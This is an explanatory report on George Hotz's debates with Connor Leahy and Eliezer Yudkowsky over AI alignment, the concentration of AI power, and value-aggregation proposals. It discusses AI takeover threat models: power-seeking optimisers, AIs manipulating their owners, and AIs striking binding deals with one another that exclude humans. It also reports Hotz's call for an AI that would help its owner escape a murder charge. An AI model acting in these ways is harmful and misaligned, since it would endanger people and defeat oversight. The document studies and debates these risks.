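# George Hotz's objection that humanity is not aligned with itself

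## What Hotz argued in the 2023 debate

The American programmer George Hotz argues that humanity is not aligned with itself, since people are already in conflict with one another. People who work on AI safety commonly fear a machine whose goals conflict with humanity's, whereas Hotz fears a powerful AI in the hands of a few people. He thinks the protection is for everybody else to have one too.

Hotz made this argument in August 2023, in a ninety-minute debate with Connor Leahy on Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast hosted by Tim Scarfe. Hotz, also known as geohot, first became famous for breaking Apple's restrictions on the iPhone and for reverse-engineering Sony's PlayStation 3, for which Sony sued him. He later started comma.ai, a company that automates driving, and tinygrad, a software framework for running neural networks. Leahy took the opposing side. The Open Source Initiative's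 *When hackers take on AI* introduced him as the founder and chief executive of Conjecture, an AI safety research start-up, and as a founder of EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models.

The debate repeatedly refers to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task, and to alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals that some person or group wants it to pursue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in the technology publication Reboot, speaks of aligning AI systems with "what the people building them are seeking to achieve". Reboot adds that, for now, those people are private companies. The technology executive Emmett Shear says in Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear* that alignment is always alignment to something, just as nobody can be connected without being connected to someone. That something, the alignment target,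 is the person, group, rule or set of values that the system is supposed to follow. Developers today mostly train systems to carry out users' tasks, which is a much narrower target than "human values".

### The chicken man

Hotz spoke first, at 00:03:17, and began by agreeing with Leahy that humanity is in trouble. He said that people had changed little between 1980 and 2020 while computers had improved, so computers would at some point overtake people. He expected this to happen gradually, with no sudden step at which a machine becomes conscious or intelligent, and he thought nothing short of war or a comparable catastrophe would reverse the trend. He thought politics might speed it up or slow it down a little, but that people could really control only who gets the new power.

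At 00:04:17, Hotz described a "chicken man", the owner of a chicken farm, who rules over many chickens though he is only one man. "Chicken man rules because of his intelligence," Hotz said, and not because of his size, since a "cow man" rules over animals much larger than himself. He called this a basic idea on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the early thinking about AI risk took place. He said he agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder and a leading pessimist about AI, on everything up to bombing the data centres.

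Unlike Yudkowsky, Hotz compared the farmer to other people equipped with an AI. Safety researchers who compare people to farm animals usually put the AI itself in the farmer's place. Hotz argued that if the authorities restrict open-source AI, or allow only trusted parties to have the computing power, those parties become the chicken man and he becomes a chicken.

A few minutes later, Hotz said, "All of humanity is unaligned against each other." This report's title paraphrases that line, and the word "incoherent", which people often attach to his view, is also a paraphrase. Hotz allowed that people have "some common values", but he thought these mattered little compared with the general effort to cheat one another. He described even cooperation as mostly two people teaming up to scam a third. He gave a similar account of the founding of the United States, saying that some people joined forces,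 called themselves America, built an army and declared themselves free. He offered no evidence beyond these examples, and Leahy, who thinks that people cooperate astonishingly well, disputed his view at once.

Hotz said he worried about alignment as a political challenge, not a technical one. He said that Google and OpenAI do not like him, while he and his own computer get along. A new mind with a new belief did not frighten him because, he argued, humanity already holds every belief there is. He feared that "a few entities" with "godlike powers" would use them to exploit him.

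### The doubt that alignment exists

Nearly an hour into the debate, Leahy said that in 20 or 50 years he hoped for a world with his friends alive and nobody at war. Hotz replied (00:57:57) with a different, broader argument, describing a world that meets those conditions but where everyone has electrodes in the brain that keep their sense of reward at its maximum. Leahy said he would hate it, and that he had other preferences, which he called aesthetic and did not claim he could write down as one function to maximise. Hotz then described a novel in which a single AI gives people anything they want as long as they harm nobody. Leahy thought this was probably a good world, but Hotz expected most of its inhabitants to end up with the electrodes.

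At 01:01:34, Hotz said he did not believe AI alignment exists at all, because it is very hard to say what world one wants. "What values are we aligning it to?" he asked, and he questioned whether it would be aligned to what the human says or what the human means.

Hotz's point here, that a single person cannot say what he wants, differs from the one in his opening statement, that people want things at one another's expense. He insisted that he was asking about Leahy alone, not the rest of the world. Earlier, around 00:53:13, Leahy had said that humans are too inconsistent to be called good, and Hotz had agreed and added that language models are just as inconsistent. The debate therefore contains two kinds of disunity, between people and within each person, and an AI with only one master would face only the second.

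Leahy said that a pause would be the right policy if alignment turned out to be hard. Shortly after 01:17:48, Hotz answered, "I still don't understand what alignment means." They then discussed a definition they credited to Yudkowsky, in which alignment is whatever, once solved, makes it a good idea to switch on a superintelligence. Hotz compared this to defining democracy as the good thing and not the bad thing. His complaint is fair, because the definition names a result without giving a way to tell whether a given system has the property. The complaint does not apply to Bostrom's narrower meaning, under which one can at least check whether a system does what its builders wanted. Leahy offered to drop the word and talk about machines that seek power.

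### The argument in steps

Put together from the opening statement and the later exchanges, the argument runs as follows.

1. Machine intelligence will pass human intelligence, and only a catastrophe would prevent it.
2. The more intelligent party rules the less intelligent one.
3. People's interests conflict, and people cooperate mainly to gain at the expense of others.
4. A powerful AI serves whoever owns and runs it.
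5. Therefore a person or small group that alone has a superintelligence will rule everyone else and exploit them.
6. AIs of roughly equal strength, in many different hands, keep one another in check.
7. Restricting or pausing AI leaves it in the hands of a few.

Conclusion: powerful AI should be in as many hands as possible, and nobody should hold most of it.

Hotz said most of this outright. He argued for the mutual check at 01:22:47 with an example from computer security. If somebody built an AI a hundred times smarter than people today, it would break into Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and take all the processors. But if Azure already had an equally powerful AI proving its security protocols correct, the attack would fail.

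Step 4 has the weakest support. Hotz asserted it of his own computer and talked about Google and OpenAI as if their systems would simply carry out the companies' wishes, but he gave no reason why a superintelligence would obey anyone. Step 2 makes this problem worse, because if intelligence puts the farmer above the chickens, a superintelligence should end up above its owner. Hotz himself said after 00:51:40 that a weaker intelligence cannot keep a stronger one in a box.

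The argument also relies on an unstated assumption that defence can keep up with attack. In his opening, Hotz noted that cryptography favours the defender and nuclear weapons the attacker, but said only that it was unclear which side AI favours. The check in step 6 also fails if all the AIs are hostile. Hotz granted this too, saying that one has to assume they are basically good because otherwise "we're dead anyway". A moment later he weakened the assumption to AIs that are "not bad", and thought that a large number of inconsistent AIs, all pulling society in different directions, would never agree on getting rid of people.

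### Three claims that are easy to run together

Quoted in a single sentence, the objection can mean any of these:

- (a) No single set of human values exists for an AI to be aligned to.
- (b) In practice an AI will serve whoever controls it.
- (c) Power over AI should therefore be spread.

The seven steps depend on conflicting interests, not on the claim about values. Two farmers who agree on every question of right and wrong can still fight over the same river, and two people of different religions can trade happily for years. The claim about values matters because it rules out an alternative to Hotz's remedy. If people shared one set of values, and somebody knew how to build an AI that followed it, a single all-powerful AI would not have to be a tyrant, and the case for spreading power would be much weaker. Hotz never stated the claim in full. He conceded some common values in his opening,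 and at 01:01:34 he asked a question without showing that it has no answer. Even if the claim is true, an AI might be aligned to some rule for combining different people's preferences, a possibility he did not discuss.

The prediction that an AI will serve its controller could be true whether or not people agree about values. A company could ignore a clear human consensus and build an AI for its own profit. For the prediction to hold, controllers must look after themselves, which Hotz argued they would, and they must actually be in control, which he mostly took for granted.

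Spreading power is a recommendation, and it needs the most support of the three. It depends on the conflict of interests, the prediction about control and the mutual check, as well as a judgement about which outcomes are worse. Hotz made that judgement explicit at 00:19:17, when he said that he would rather live in fear of a neighbour with a rocket launcher than under an absolutely tyrannical government. Someone with the opposite preference could accept every factual step and still reject his conclusion.

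### What Hotz proposed to do

His remedy has three parts. The personal part is an AI that each person owns and runs, which he described at 00:07:50 as a defence against the flood of machine-made manipulation he expected, such as cloned voices on the telephone. The best protection he could think of was an AI in his own room that was on his side. After 00:48:14 he gave the more everyday example of spam. He said that Google's filter cannot catch the spam he receives and that large organisations push noise of their own, so he wanted a clever program that worked only for him. This is part of a wider ideal he calls individual sovereignty, in which people produce their own food, water, electricity and health care off the grid. He did not want anyone to be invulnerable, and said a good balance is one where it takes a whole crowd to bring one person down.

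The second part is open-source release. At 01:06:25 Leahy asked what would happen if the two of them discovered a powerful new algorithm in a basement and Hotz posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Hotz said mostly good things would happen. He did not believe a discovery could give a millionfold advantage. He thought a tenfold advantage was possible but would not upset the balance. He considered secrecy the greater risk, because federal agents would come and take the algorithm, and then the worst people would have it.

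The third part is a limit on computing power, the only part that calls for regulation. Leahy had proposed a temporary ceiling on the total amount of computation. At 01:02:31 Hotz proposed to limit each organisation's share instead. He borrowed the term "51 percent attack" from cryptocurrency, where anyone who controls most of a network's computing power can rewrite its records. He said no organisation should be able to mount such an attack on the world's computers, and that the cap should perhaps be as low as 20 percent. A cap just under 51 percent would let two organisations own practically everything, while a cap of 20 percent would require at least five, though any three of those could still combine into a majority. Leahy objected that some companies also have far better software, which a count of hardware misses, and Hotz suggested forcing them to publish it. He did not say who would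 measure the hardware or enforce these rules, which is an awkward omission because his greatest fear is a government that nobody can compete with.

### Restatements up to November 2026

Hotz still recommends the same remedy, but he has changed his views on the pace of AI and on whether it would obey its makers. In August 2023, the day after a separate debate with Yudkowsky, he estimated the computing power of all the world's machines at 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is 10²¹ operations a second) and that of all human brains at 160,000 zettaflops. Machines would need about 16 more doublings to catch up, which would take roughly 64 years at the rate he expected of one doubling every four years.

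The same post gives a reason to expect that AIs will not gang up on people. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Yudkowsky thought that superintelligent AIs could find a way to cooperate even when they play only once. Hotz was "99% sure" that complex systems in the real world could not. Researchers had shown that such cooperation is possible between programs that can read each other's source code, but Hotz pointed out that no sensible negotiator would hand over its source code. If he is right, AIs are less likely to conspire against people, but also less likely to be at peace with each other.

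In 2023 Hotz had mostly predicted that an AI would side with its owner, but by July 2026 he was demanding it. *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026) describes "Plan L, for local", an AI that never refuses its owner anything. It would find the cheapest hotel, strip the advertisements from a Kindle, and help its owner get away with murder. Hotz asked ChatGPT for help with the murder case, got little, and counted that as a failed alignment test. "If you can't kick it, it's not aligned with you," he wrote. He was arguing against companies that build in refusals and against a proposed AI consortium that he regarded as world government.

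That post also undercuts the chicken man. Hotz wrote that intelligence is only "the current bottleneck for a few things" and that nobody can take over the world with tokens, the fragments of text that a language model produces. A day later, in *I love LLMs, I hate hype* (2026), he offered to bet everything he had against a sudden AI takeover, and attributed the case against open source to companies' fear that their product will become a cheap commodity.

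Four months later, *My Empire of Dirt* (2026) took a very different tone. In it, Hotz accused Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, of working towards a "singleton", a single power with no rivals. He expected the attempt to lead to a third world war, and argued that such an AI would not need customers, suppliers, Anthropic or its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He explained that he had not believed in AI doom because he had thought no capable person would be "stupid enough to summon the demon and think it would serve them". This is hard to reconcile with step 4 of his 2023 argument. If a superintelligence serves nobody, the problem is no longer only who owns it, and Hotz has moved considerably closer to Leahy's position.

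In *AI is Now Smarter than Me* (2026), geohot reported that, as of 30 November 2026, new models were beating him at writing small blocks of code and at programming graphics chips. He called his earlier belief that progress would level off "dumb". He took AI safety more seriously and was more afraid of a singleton, although he still thought anyone was unlikely to gain a decisive advantage. He would even support a pause if it could happen by magic, but he feared that any real pause would centralise power, and he preferred to take his chances with nature than with "Psychopaths". He thanked the labs that still publish their models, and he was running one of those models on machines he owns.

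## How Leahy answered, and what Hotz said back

In the August 2023 debate, Leahy began his reply (00:08:50) by agreeing with much of what Hotz had said. He thought misuse of a powerful AI would be horrible, and in one respect worse than an AI that escaped control, because almost only misuse could lead to vast suffering, which he considered worse than extinction. He would rather face a "paperclip maximiser", the stock example of an AI that turns everything into a worthless product, than a superintelligence that obeyed a sadistic psychopath. But he did not expect anyone to get a superintelligence to obey them.

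### Control before ownership

Leahy argued that getting a superintelligence to do what its owner wants is a hard technical problem and that researchers were not on track to solve it. Without a solution, he expected superintelligences to fight or work with one another and ignore people. He also turned the chicken man against Hotz. Farmers keep chickens for their meat, and a farmer who found a better source of meat would have no reason to keep them. He added that horses did badly once people stopped using them for transport. Leahy did think the problem could be solved, and guessed that Hotz and a group of other smart people could do it in about ten years. (Transcripts in which he calls it "unsolvable" appear to have lost a "not".)

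Hotz returned to this point only at 00:32:31, and mainly disputed the speed. He could not see how a "hard take-off", a sudden jump to superintelligence, would happen. Leahy said somebody might stumble on an algorithm so efficient that a mobile phone could run a human-level AI. Hotz answered that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, citing the history of factoring algorithms, and that discoveries take years to turn into products. Leahy then said that a sudden jump was not his main expectation, but that a modest increase in scale could matter a great deal. A human brain, he said, is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet humans went from having no technology to space travel in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

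They also disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Leahy wanted to pause for a few years and cap the size of training runs at a low level. Hotz objected that this treats waiting as safe, even though nuclear weapons could destroy the world at any minute. He compared this reasoning to blaming a driving device for one accident when there would have been five without the device. He accepted that a much higher cap might make sense. He was not scared of language models, since they learn from human writing, but he would be more worried by a model as good as GPT-4 that had learned without human examples, as the game-playing program MuZero did.

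Slower progress gives researchers more time, but it does not show that they will succeed, so Hotz did not answer Leahy's main point. But if researchers did learn to make a superintelligence obey, as Hotz had assumed, the question of who owns it would remain, and its first owner could become the chicken man. People working on control therefore have a reason to settle who will own it before they succeed.

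### Whether peace rests on agreement or on force

Leahy considered himself more optimistic about people than Hotz. He called it a miracle whenever two adult men meet and do not kill each other, since male chimpanzees from rival bands usually fight. He described a video of a furious row in an Eastern European parliament where nobody threw a punch, and said that 200 years earlier there would probably have been gunfire. He attributed this restraint to coordination rather than human goodness. He regards coordination as a technology that people can improve by inventing better institutions, and he wanted institutions for AI that give everyone an incentive to cooperate.

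Hotz answered at 00:15:18 that this peace comes from domination. He said that a chimpanzee has a chance against another chimpanzee, but that he himself would have none against the FBI. He thought fear and propaganda had made people so docile that they no longer thought of throwing a punch. He agreed that a single all-powerful AI would also produce coordination, just as one man with a gun can coordinate ten people without guns.

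Leahy asked who lives in greater fear, the median person in the United States or the median person in Somalia. Hotz said the American was less afraid, but that in Somalia "you have a chance". Leahy asked why Hotz did not live there. Hotz compared himself to a tiger that knows it belongs in the wild but prefers the zoo, where keepers bring it chopped meat, and said he was not strong enough to refuse. He then said, more practically, that America offered a better chance of building an AI, and with it a spaceship to escape from everybody. Leahy asked whether tigers might build a zoo together because they disliked the wild. Hotz had no objection, but said that zoos do not come about that way.

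Both men had a point about history, and Leahy readily granted that democracies prospered partly because they could raise large armies. Hotz also conceded (00:28:51) that he was taking an extreme position and that governments solve some problems to everyone's benefit. This weakens his opening claim that people team up mainly to cheat others. His practical reason for staying in America weakens it further, because the society he called tyrannical was the one where he could hope to build advanced technology.

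Leahy and Hotz never agreed on how far voluntary cooperation can extend. At 01:14:35 Leahy asked whether they could agree not to destroy the planet. Hotz said they could, and so could any group within "a Dunbar number", the roughly 150 people one person can maintain stable relationships with. He thought only tyranny could enforce such a pact on everyone, and he would rather die than accept tyranny. Leahy replied that a pact can restrict its members without tyrannising them, since each gives up only the freedom to build a doomsday device. Neither offered evidence about pacts that cover everyone.

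### The jailbreak challenge

At 00:48:14 Hotz said that alignment is not a hard problem. He argued that an AI is aligned with you if you own the computer, run the software and develop it yourself. Leahy hypothetically offered him a budget, a computer and Meta's language model LLaMA 65B, and asked for an equally capable model that nobody could jailbreak, meaning get it to break its rules with a cleverly worded input. Hotz said he could not do it, and Leahy asked why not, if the model was aligned.

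Hotz replied that Leahy was asking for "unexploitability", which is separate from alignment. He said that when he wants something from a person, he asks whether the person is willing and whether they are able, and that the same two questions apply to an AI. A chess program that loses is still trying to win. He said he could build a system that was on his side, but not one that was impossible to exploit, especially for a stronger intelligence. Leahy thought the distinction was useful but the boundary fuzzy, because it can be hard to tell whether a system that failed lacked skill or was pursuing something else.

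The distinction makes sense for people, since a loyal bodyguard can be tricked without being a traitor. But the chess example fits jailbreaks badly. A losing chess program is still playing for its owner, while a jailbroken assistant applies its full skill to the attacker's request. The jailbreak has changed the assistant's target, which is what Hotz said he was not worried about.

The weakness also affects the job Hotz has in mind. He wants a personal AI to deal with spam and fake callers, so much of its input would come from people trying to manipulate it. Leahy asked why he could not build AIs to target Hotz's AI. Hotz agreed that his AI would not be immune, and said a weaker intelligence can never stand up to a stronger one. If so, a private AI would protect its owner only from AIs of about the same strength. It would still have the advantage that no company with its own interests stands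 between it and the user. But most owners will not develop the software themselves, and Hotz gave no reason why buying a computer would make someone else's model serve the buyer's interests.

### Dividing the world among people who disagree

Leahy did not think an AI had to follow one set of values. He did not claim to have a single function to maximise even for himself. One person might want wild tigers to exist, and another might want a certain religion or kind of art to survive. He wanted people to trade, so that each could spend resources on what they cared about.

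At 00:58:56 Leahy applied this to AI. People would coordinate on a large scale to build an aligned AI, which would then distribute intelligence, matter and energy through a "value handshake", an agreement between parties who keep their different goals. Some people would pool their resources with like-minded people, and others would live apart. Hotz had said that he would use an AI to leave Earth at nearly the speed of light, behind a shield that blocked all communication. Leahy said he would like to live in a world where Hotz could do that, and that the right to leave was the first thing he wanted from any country.

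Hotz had objected to this at 00:27:07, saying that nobody can buy an aesthetic that conflicts with the system selling it. Leahy replied that people still have free time, which a system that took everything from them would not allow. They then argued about whether America or China is more capitalist and did not come back to the point.

Leahy's proposal shows that aligning an AI with people can be meaningful even if they disagree about values, as long as they agree on a division. But some wishes are hard to satisfy this way. Leahy said that many people care about the whole course of the universe, and that some want struggle and heroism to exist. A person who wants nobody anywhere to live in a simulated paradise cannot get that by receiving a share. Leahy also did not say how large each person's share would be or who would enforce the agreement, and he admitted that he did not know how to satisfy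 everyone's values.

### Power-seeking without the word "alignment"

After offering to drop the word, Leahy argued (after 01:17:48) that a system that is very good at reaching goals will tend to seek power, whatever its goals are. A chess program would trade a pawn for a queen, although nobody told it to collect queens, because a queen can do more. Similarly, a system can reach most goals more easily if it keeps running and has energy, resources and intelligence. An AI that gathers these things and ignores human wishes will leave people without what they want.

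This argument does not depend on whether humanity agrees about anything. Hotz resisted it at first, saying that people crave power because their ancestors fought to the death for billions of years, while AI has no such ancestry. After Leahy explained the chess example, Hotz conceded that power-seeking is "inevitable in an optimizer". He did not expect it to emerge from GPT models, but he thought people would build an algorithm that sought power.

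Hotz then asked whether such an AI would actually get power. He said that he seeks power himself and people keep thwarting him. Leahy answered that Hotz would succeed if he were a hundred times smarter, and Hotz replied that this would be true only if everyone else stayed the same. Hotz also claimed that every human is already as power-seeking as possible, which would make today's society a fair test of how such beings live together. Leahy disagreed, saying that very few people pursue a goal for more than a few steps. If he is right, the present balance of power among people depends partly on their lack of persistence, which AIs might not share.

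Leahy also asked why a power-seeking AI would not manipulate its own owner. Hotz admitted that he could not stop it. He said he would treat it as a friend, promise it freedom and lobby for its rights, and he expected it to harm him only if he held it back. Leahy thought that, by default, an AI would not care how nice anyone was to it. He said the problem would be solved if Hotz knew how to build one that did care. Hotz doubted that building one was technically possible, so he could only hope that an AI would side with its owner, as he had earlier claimed it would.

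### Whether rival AIs would spare people

After these concessions, Hotz's case rested on AIs keeping one another in check. He said after 00:54:12 that if AIs on one side of politics proposed to get rid of people, AIs on the other side would oppose it. Leahy said the AIs would not need to agree to get rid of people. Each could pursue some project that had no place for humans, and people would lose out as a side effect. He also asked how more conflict, with more energy behind it, could make an unstable world more stable. Hotz answered that the world had become frighteningly stable, with only about two and a half truly sovereign countries left.

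Leahy then asked about the people who would receive the technology, including a small minority who say openly that they want humanity to die out. Hotz accepted that open release would reach them, just as the messaging app Signal reaches terrorists, but he still considered Signal a great good. He thought such extremists were more likely than the government to kill most people, but that the government was more likely to kill everyone. Leahy next imagined a device, made from kitchen tools, that would destroy the universe and could not be defended against. Hotz said that everyone would then be dead whatever they did. His argument therefore depends heavily on defence being possible. If attack has the advantage, giving the technology to more people makes it more likely that one of them will attack, and Leahy wanted a policy that might save people even then.

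Hotz faced a sharper version of the objection on 15 August 2023, in a 90-minute debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, moderated by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Yudkowsky compared people to planets, helpful AIs to moons and superintelligences to suns, and said that no number of planets and moons outweighs a sun. Hotz asked why the two sides would be humans and machines, when humans fight wars among themselves. Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to avoid fighting one another because they would be clever enough to strike a deal. He also thought they would move against humans early, since humans could build rival superintelligences.

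Yudkowsky closed with a comparison to perpetual motion. An inventor can add gears until nobody understands the machine, but no arrangement of gears creates energy. He argued that, similarly, if no superintelligence in a group wants people to live and be free, no clever scheme for playing them off against each other will produce that result. The comparison is too strong if taken literally, because rivalry can produce results that no rival wants, as when competing shops lower their prices. But shops compete for customers because customers have money, so Hotz would have to show that people will still have something the AIs need.

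### The prisoner's dilemma

Near the end of the debate, Hotz said they had found their real disagreement, which was whether superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Suppose two AIs, A and B, each decide whether to hold back (cooperate) or attack (defect). *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gives the traditional payoffs, shown here with A's points first.

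| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so each ends up with 1 point when both could have had 3. A promise to cooperate doesn't change this, because each AI still gains by breaking it.

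A binding contract does change the result. If the AIs agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the victim 3 points, the defector ends up with 2 points instead of 5, and the victim with 3 instead of 0. Cooperating then earns 3 whatever the other AI does, while defecting earns 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if it defects, so both cooperate. Any transfer of more than 2 points would be enough.

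Repeated play can also make cooperation worthwhile. If each AI cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever, lasting cooperation is worth 3/(1 − d) points on average, where d is the probability of another round. Defecting immediately is worth 5 + d/(1 − d), so cooperation is at least as good when d is one half or more. Hotz's claim was about a single round, which is the right model for a surprise attack that destroys the victim, because the victim cannot retaliate.

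Experiments with language models partly support both men. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six models play four such dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. With no way to bind one another, the recent models defected almost every time. When the models could propose contracts, vote on them and then play under the winner, they recovered about 80 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with about a quarter to a third when they relied on reputation. Hotz was therefore right about how such agents play when nothing binds them, but they readily used contracts to cooperate when they could. The rules of the game enforced those contracts, however, and superintelligences would have to find their own way to enforce theirs.

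### Deals between programs that can read each other

Yudkowsky had helped develop one possible substitute for an enforcer, in which each player is a program that reads the other's source code before it moves. The simplest version cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces this version to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 and calls it brittle, because an irrelevant comment in one program's code makes both defect.

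*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, 2014) presents a sturdier method. Its program FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects, so no opponent can exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself. A proof that the FairBots cooperate would make them cooperate, so the proof exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

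In his post the next day, geohot argued that real AIs will be inscrutable grids of numbers instead of formal systems, that they have limited time, and that the method cannot work for programs in general. The last point is true but a limited problem, since a FairBot that finds no proof defects, and two suitable programs can still cooperate. The method can also work with limited time, since *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends it to programs with limited computing power. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe a similar program that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length and cooperates with itself if that length is large enough.

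Hotz's doubt about practical AIs has better support. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysis of the opponent's code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. Language models have since become fairly good at the task. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models whether each of 239 programs would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates, and the best model answered correctly about 88 percent of the time. That is well short of a proof, and the models were reading ordinary Python code, which is much easier to inspect than a neural network.

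Each AI could partly address Hotz's worry about handing over source code by keeping its own code secret and sending a small, readable program to negotiate for it. Something must still make the senders honour the result, and a sender might show one program and run another. Hotz was right that secrecy matters. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, cooperation rose as programs learned more about one another, and with no information the players faced the ordinary game. Keeping rival AIs opaque to each other might therefore help stop them from conspiring.

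### Who is inside the deal

The balance of power that Hotz wants depends on who can make binding deals with whom. If AIs can make binding deals with one another but not with people, they can divide the world's resources among themselves and leave humans out. A thousand AIs would then protect people no better than one. If people can join the deals, something like Leahy's handshake becomes possible, but people would need something to offer or some way to retaliate.

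Unconditional friendliness would be a poor way to join. Barasz and colleagues preferred a second program, PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates, because PrudentBot loses nothing by defecting. Hotz's plan to be nice to his AI and let it go free, whatever it does, looks much like the program that always cooperates.

If no AI can bind another to an agreement, as Hotz believes, a conspiracy against people is less likely, and an AI might even want human allies. But AIs that cannot make peace have reason to keep arming and to seize resources before their rivals do, and people need many of the same resources. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* points out that AIs' failure to cooperate with one another does not make them friendly to humans. Hotz expected them to go for easier targets first, such as Jupiter.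 When Patel asked what would stop them from coming for people then, Hotz said that this would be slow and was a problem for future generations.

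## Proposals for an AI that serves people who disagree

Leahy's value handshake left open how large each person's share would be. Several researchers have tried to specify more precisely what an AI should do when the people it serves want incompatible things. If any of their proposals works, an AI can have something to be aligned to even when people are in conflict.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised nearly the same objection as Hotz in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), which he addressed to AI safety researchers eleven months before Hotz's debate with Leahy. He argued that people are in conflict at every level above the individual, so aligning an AI with "humans in general" would be very hard. He thought researchers tended to imagine either one user or all of humanity, while many real systems would serve groups in between. A household robot might serve two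 parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. Miller offered no answer, and he thought it likely that somebody had already dealt with the question.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky had proposed an answer 18 years earlier. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that a superintelligence should do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more and thought better. He began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would follow his instruction without helping him. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to everyone alive. The AI would predict what people would want under four conditions:

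- They know more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was.
- They think faster and better, and so notice what they would otherwise have missed.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI should disregard the wish.
- They have grown up further together, so that their wishes develop through contact with other people.

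The AI would then act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted it to consider how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people share it, so a strong and clear preference of 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60 percent. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a particular future. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of people who all want to avoid being turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should keep them from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

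Under CEV, disagreement limits what the AI does but still leaves it with a goal. How much it could do depends on whether people who disagree now would agree after more thought, and nobody has a way to run the extrapolation that would show this. Yudkowsky admitted that 80 percent of people might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He refused to build in a rule against this because he thought programmers who fixed the outcome in advance would be taking over the world themselves.

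Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving anyone a motive to fight over the AI's design. He imagined a man named Dennis who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky said he would delete an adviser's own name from any advice before reading it, so Dennis would have to recommend a general policy. He also imagined terrorists asking what advice they would give an atheist American who was building a superintelligence. The American would refuse to serve only Islam, so the best advice they could give him would be to include everybody, and they should then follow that advice themselves.

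This reasoning appeals to people who do not know who will build the AI, but someone who is about to build it can ignore this reasoning. In a related comment on the Arbital page, a reader argued that giving every living person equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to build a different AI or block this one. The reader also listed rival schemes, such as weighting people by their present influence or including the dead, and thought none stood out enough to end the argument.

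Arbital describes a safeguard in case most people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. The AI would work out the wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by contribution, and give them an up-or-down vote on the result extrapolated from everyone. If they voted it down, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would disregard others if given the power. If the contributors rejected that too, the AI would shut down. This could stop a selfish majority, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

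Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, objected that the proposal, published by the Singularity Institute (SIAI), neglects politics. Yudkowsky had told readers to put political arguments aside, arguing that well-meaning but careless researchers were more likely than terrorists to build a disastrous AI first. Hibbard expected the US government to take over any small project that came close to success and to threaten its staff with prison. He said this had happened to George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who filed a patent application for an encryption device in 1977. Hibbard also doubted that the extrapolated wishes would converge, and pointed out that if they didn't, nothing in the plan would stop other groups from building an AI by other means.

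Hibbard's political point supports Hotz's prediction that an AI will serve whoever controls it, but not the claim that an AI would have nothing to be aligned to.

### Operators and the people they affect

Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. In "direct alignment", an AI pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effects on other people. In "social alignment", its goals also fit those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and it makes them more politically polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, but social alignment has failed. The AI that Hotz demanded in 2026, which would help its owner get away with murder,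 would be directly aligned and socially misaligned.

An AI can be aligned with its operator but not with society because of externalities, which are effects on people who have neither agreed to them nor been compensated. Korinek and Balwit want decisions about AI to account for the harm to everyone affected, which an operator has little reason to consider, but they do not want to eliminate every externality. An AI that creates great value but displaces some jobs may still be worth having, and a tax on it could support the workers who lose out.

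Korinek and Balwit call an AI socially aligned if it never goes against the rankings of outcomes on which people generally agree. They accept that society has no complete ranking of all possible outcomes. People may agree that A is better than both B and C while disagreeing about which of B and C is better. Where they disagree, people may still agree to let the operator choose, as they do when companies design products. If they cannot agree even on that, governance has to settle the conflict through laws, taxes, individual rights and rules that apply directly to AI systems.

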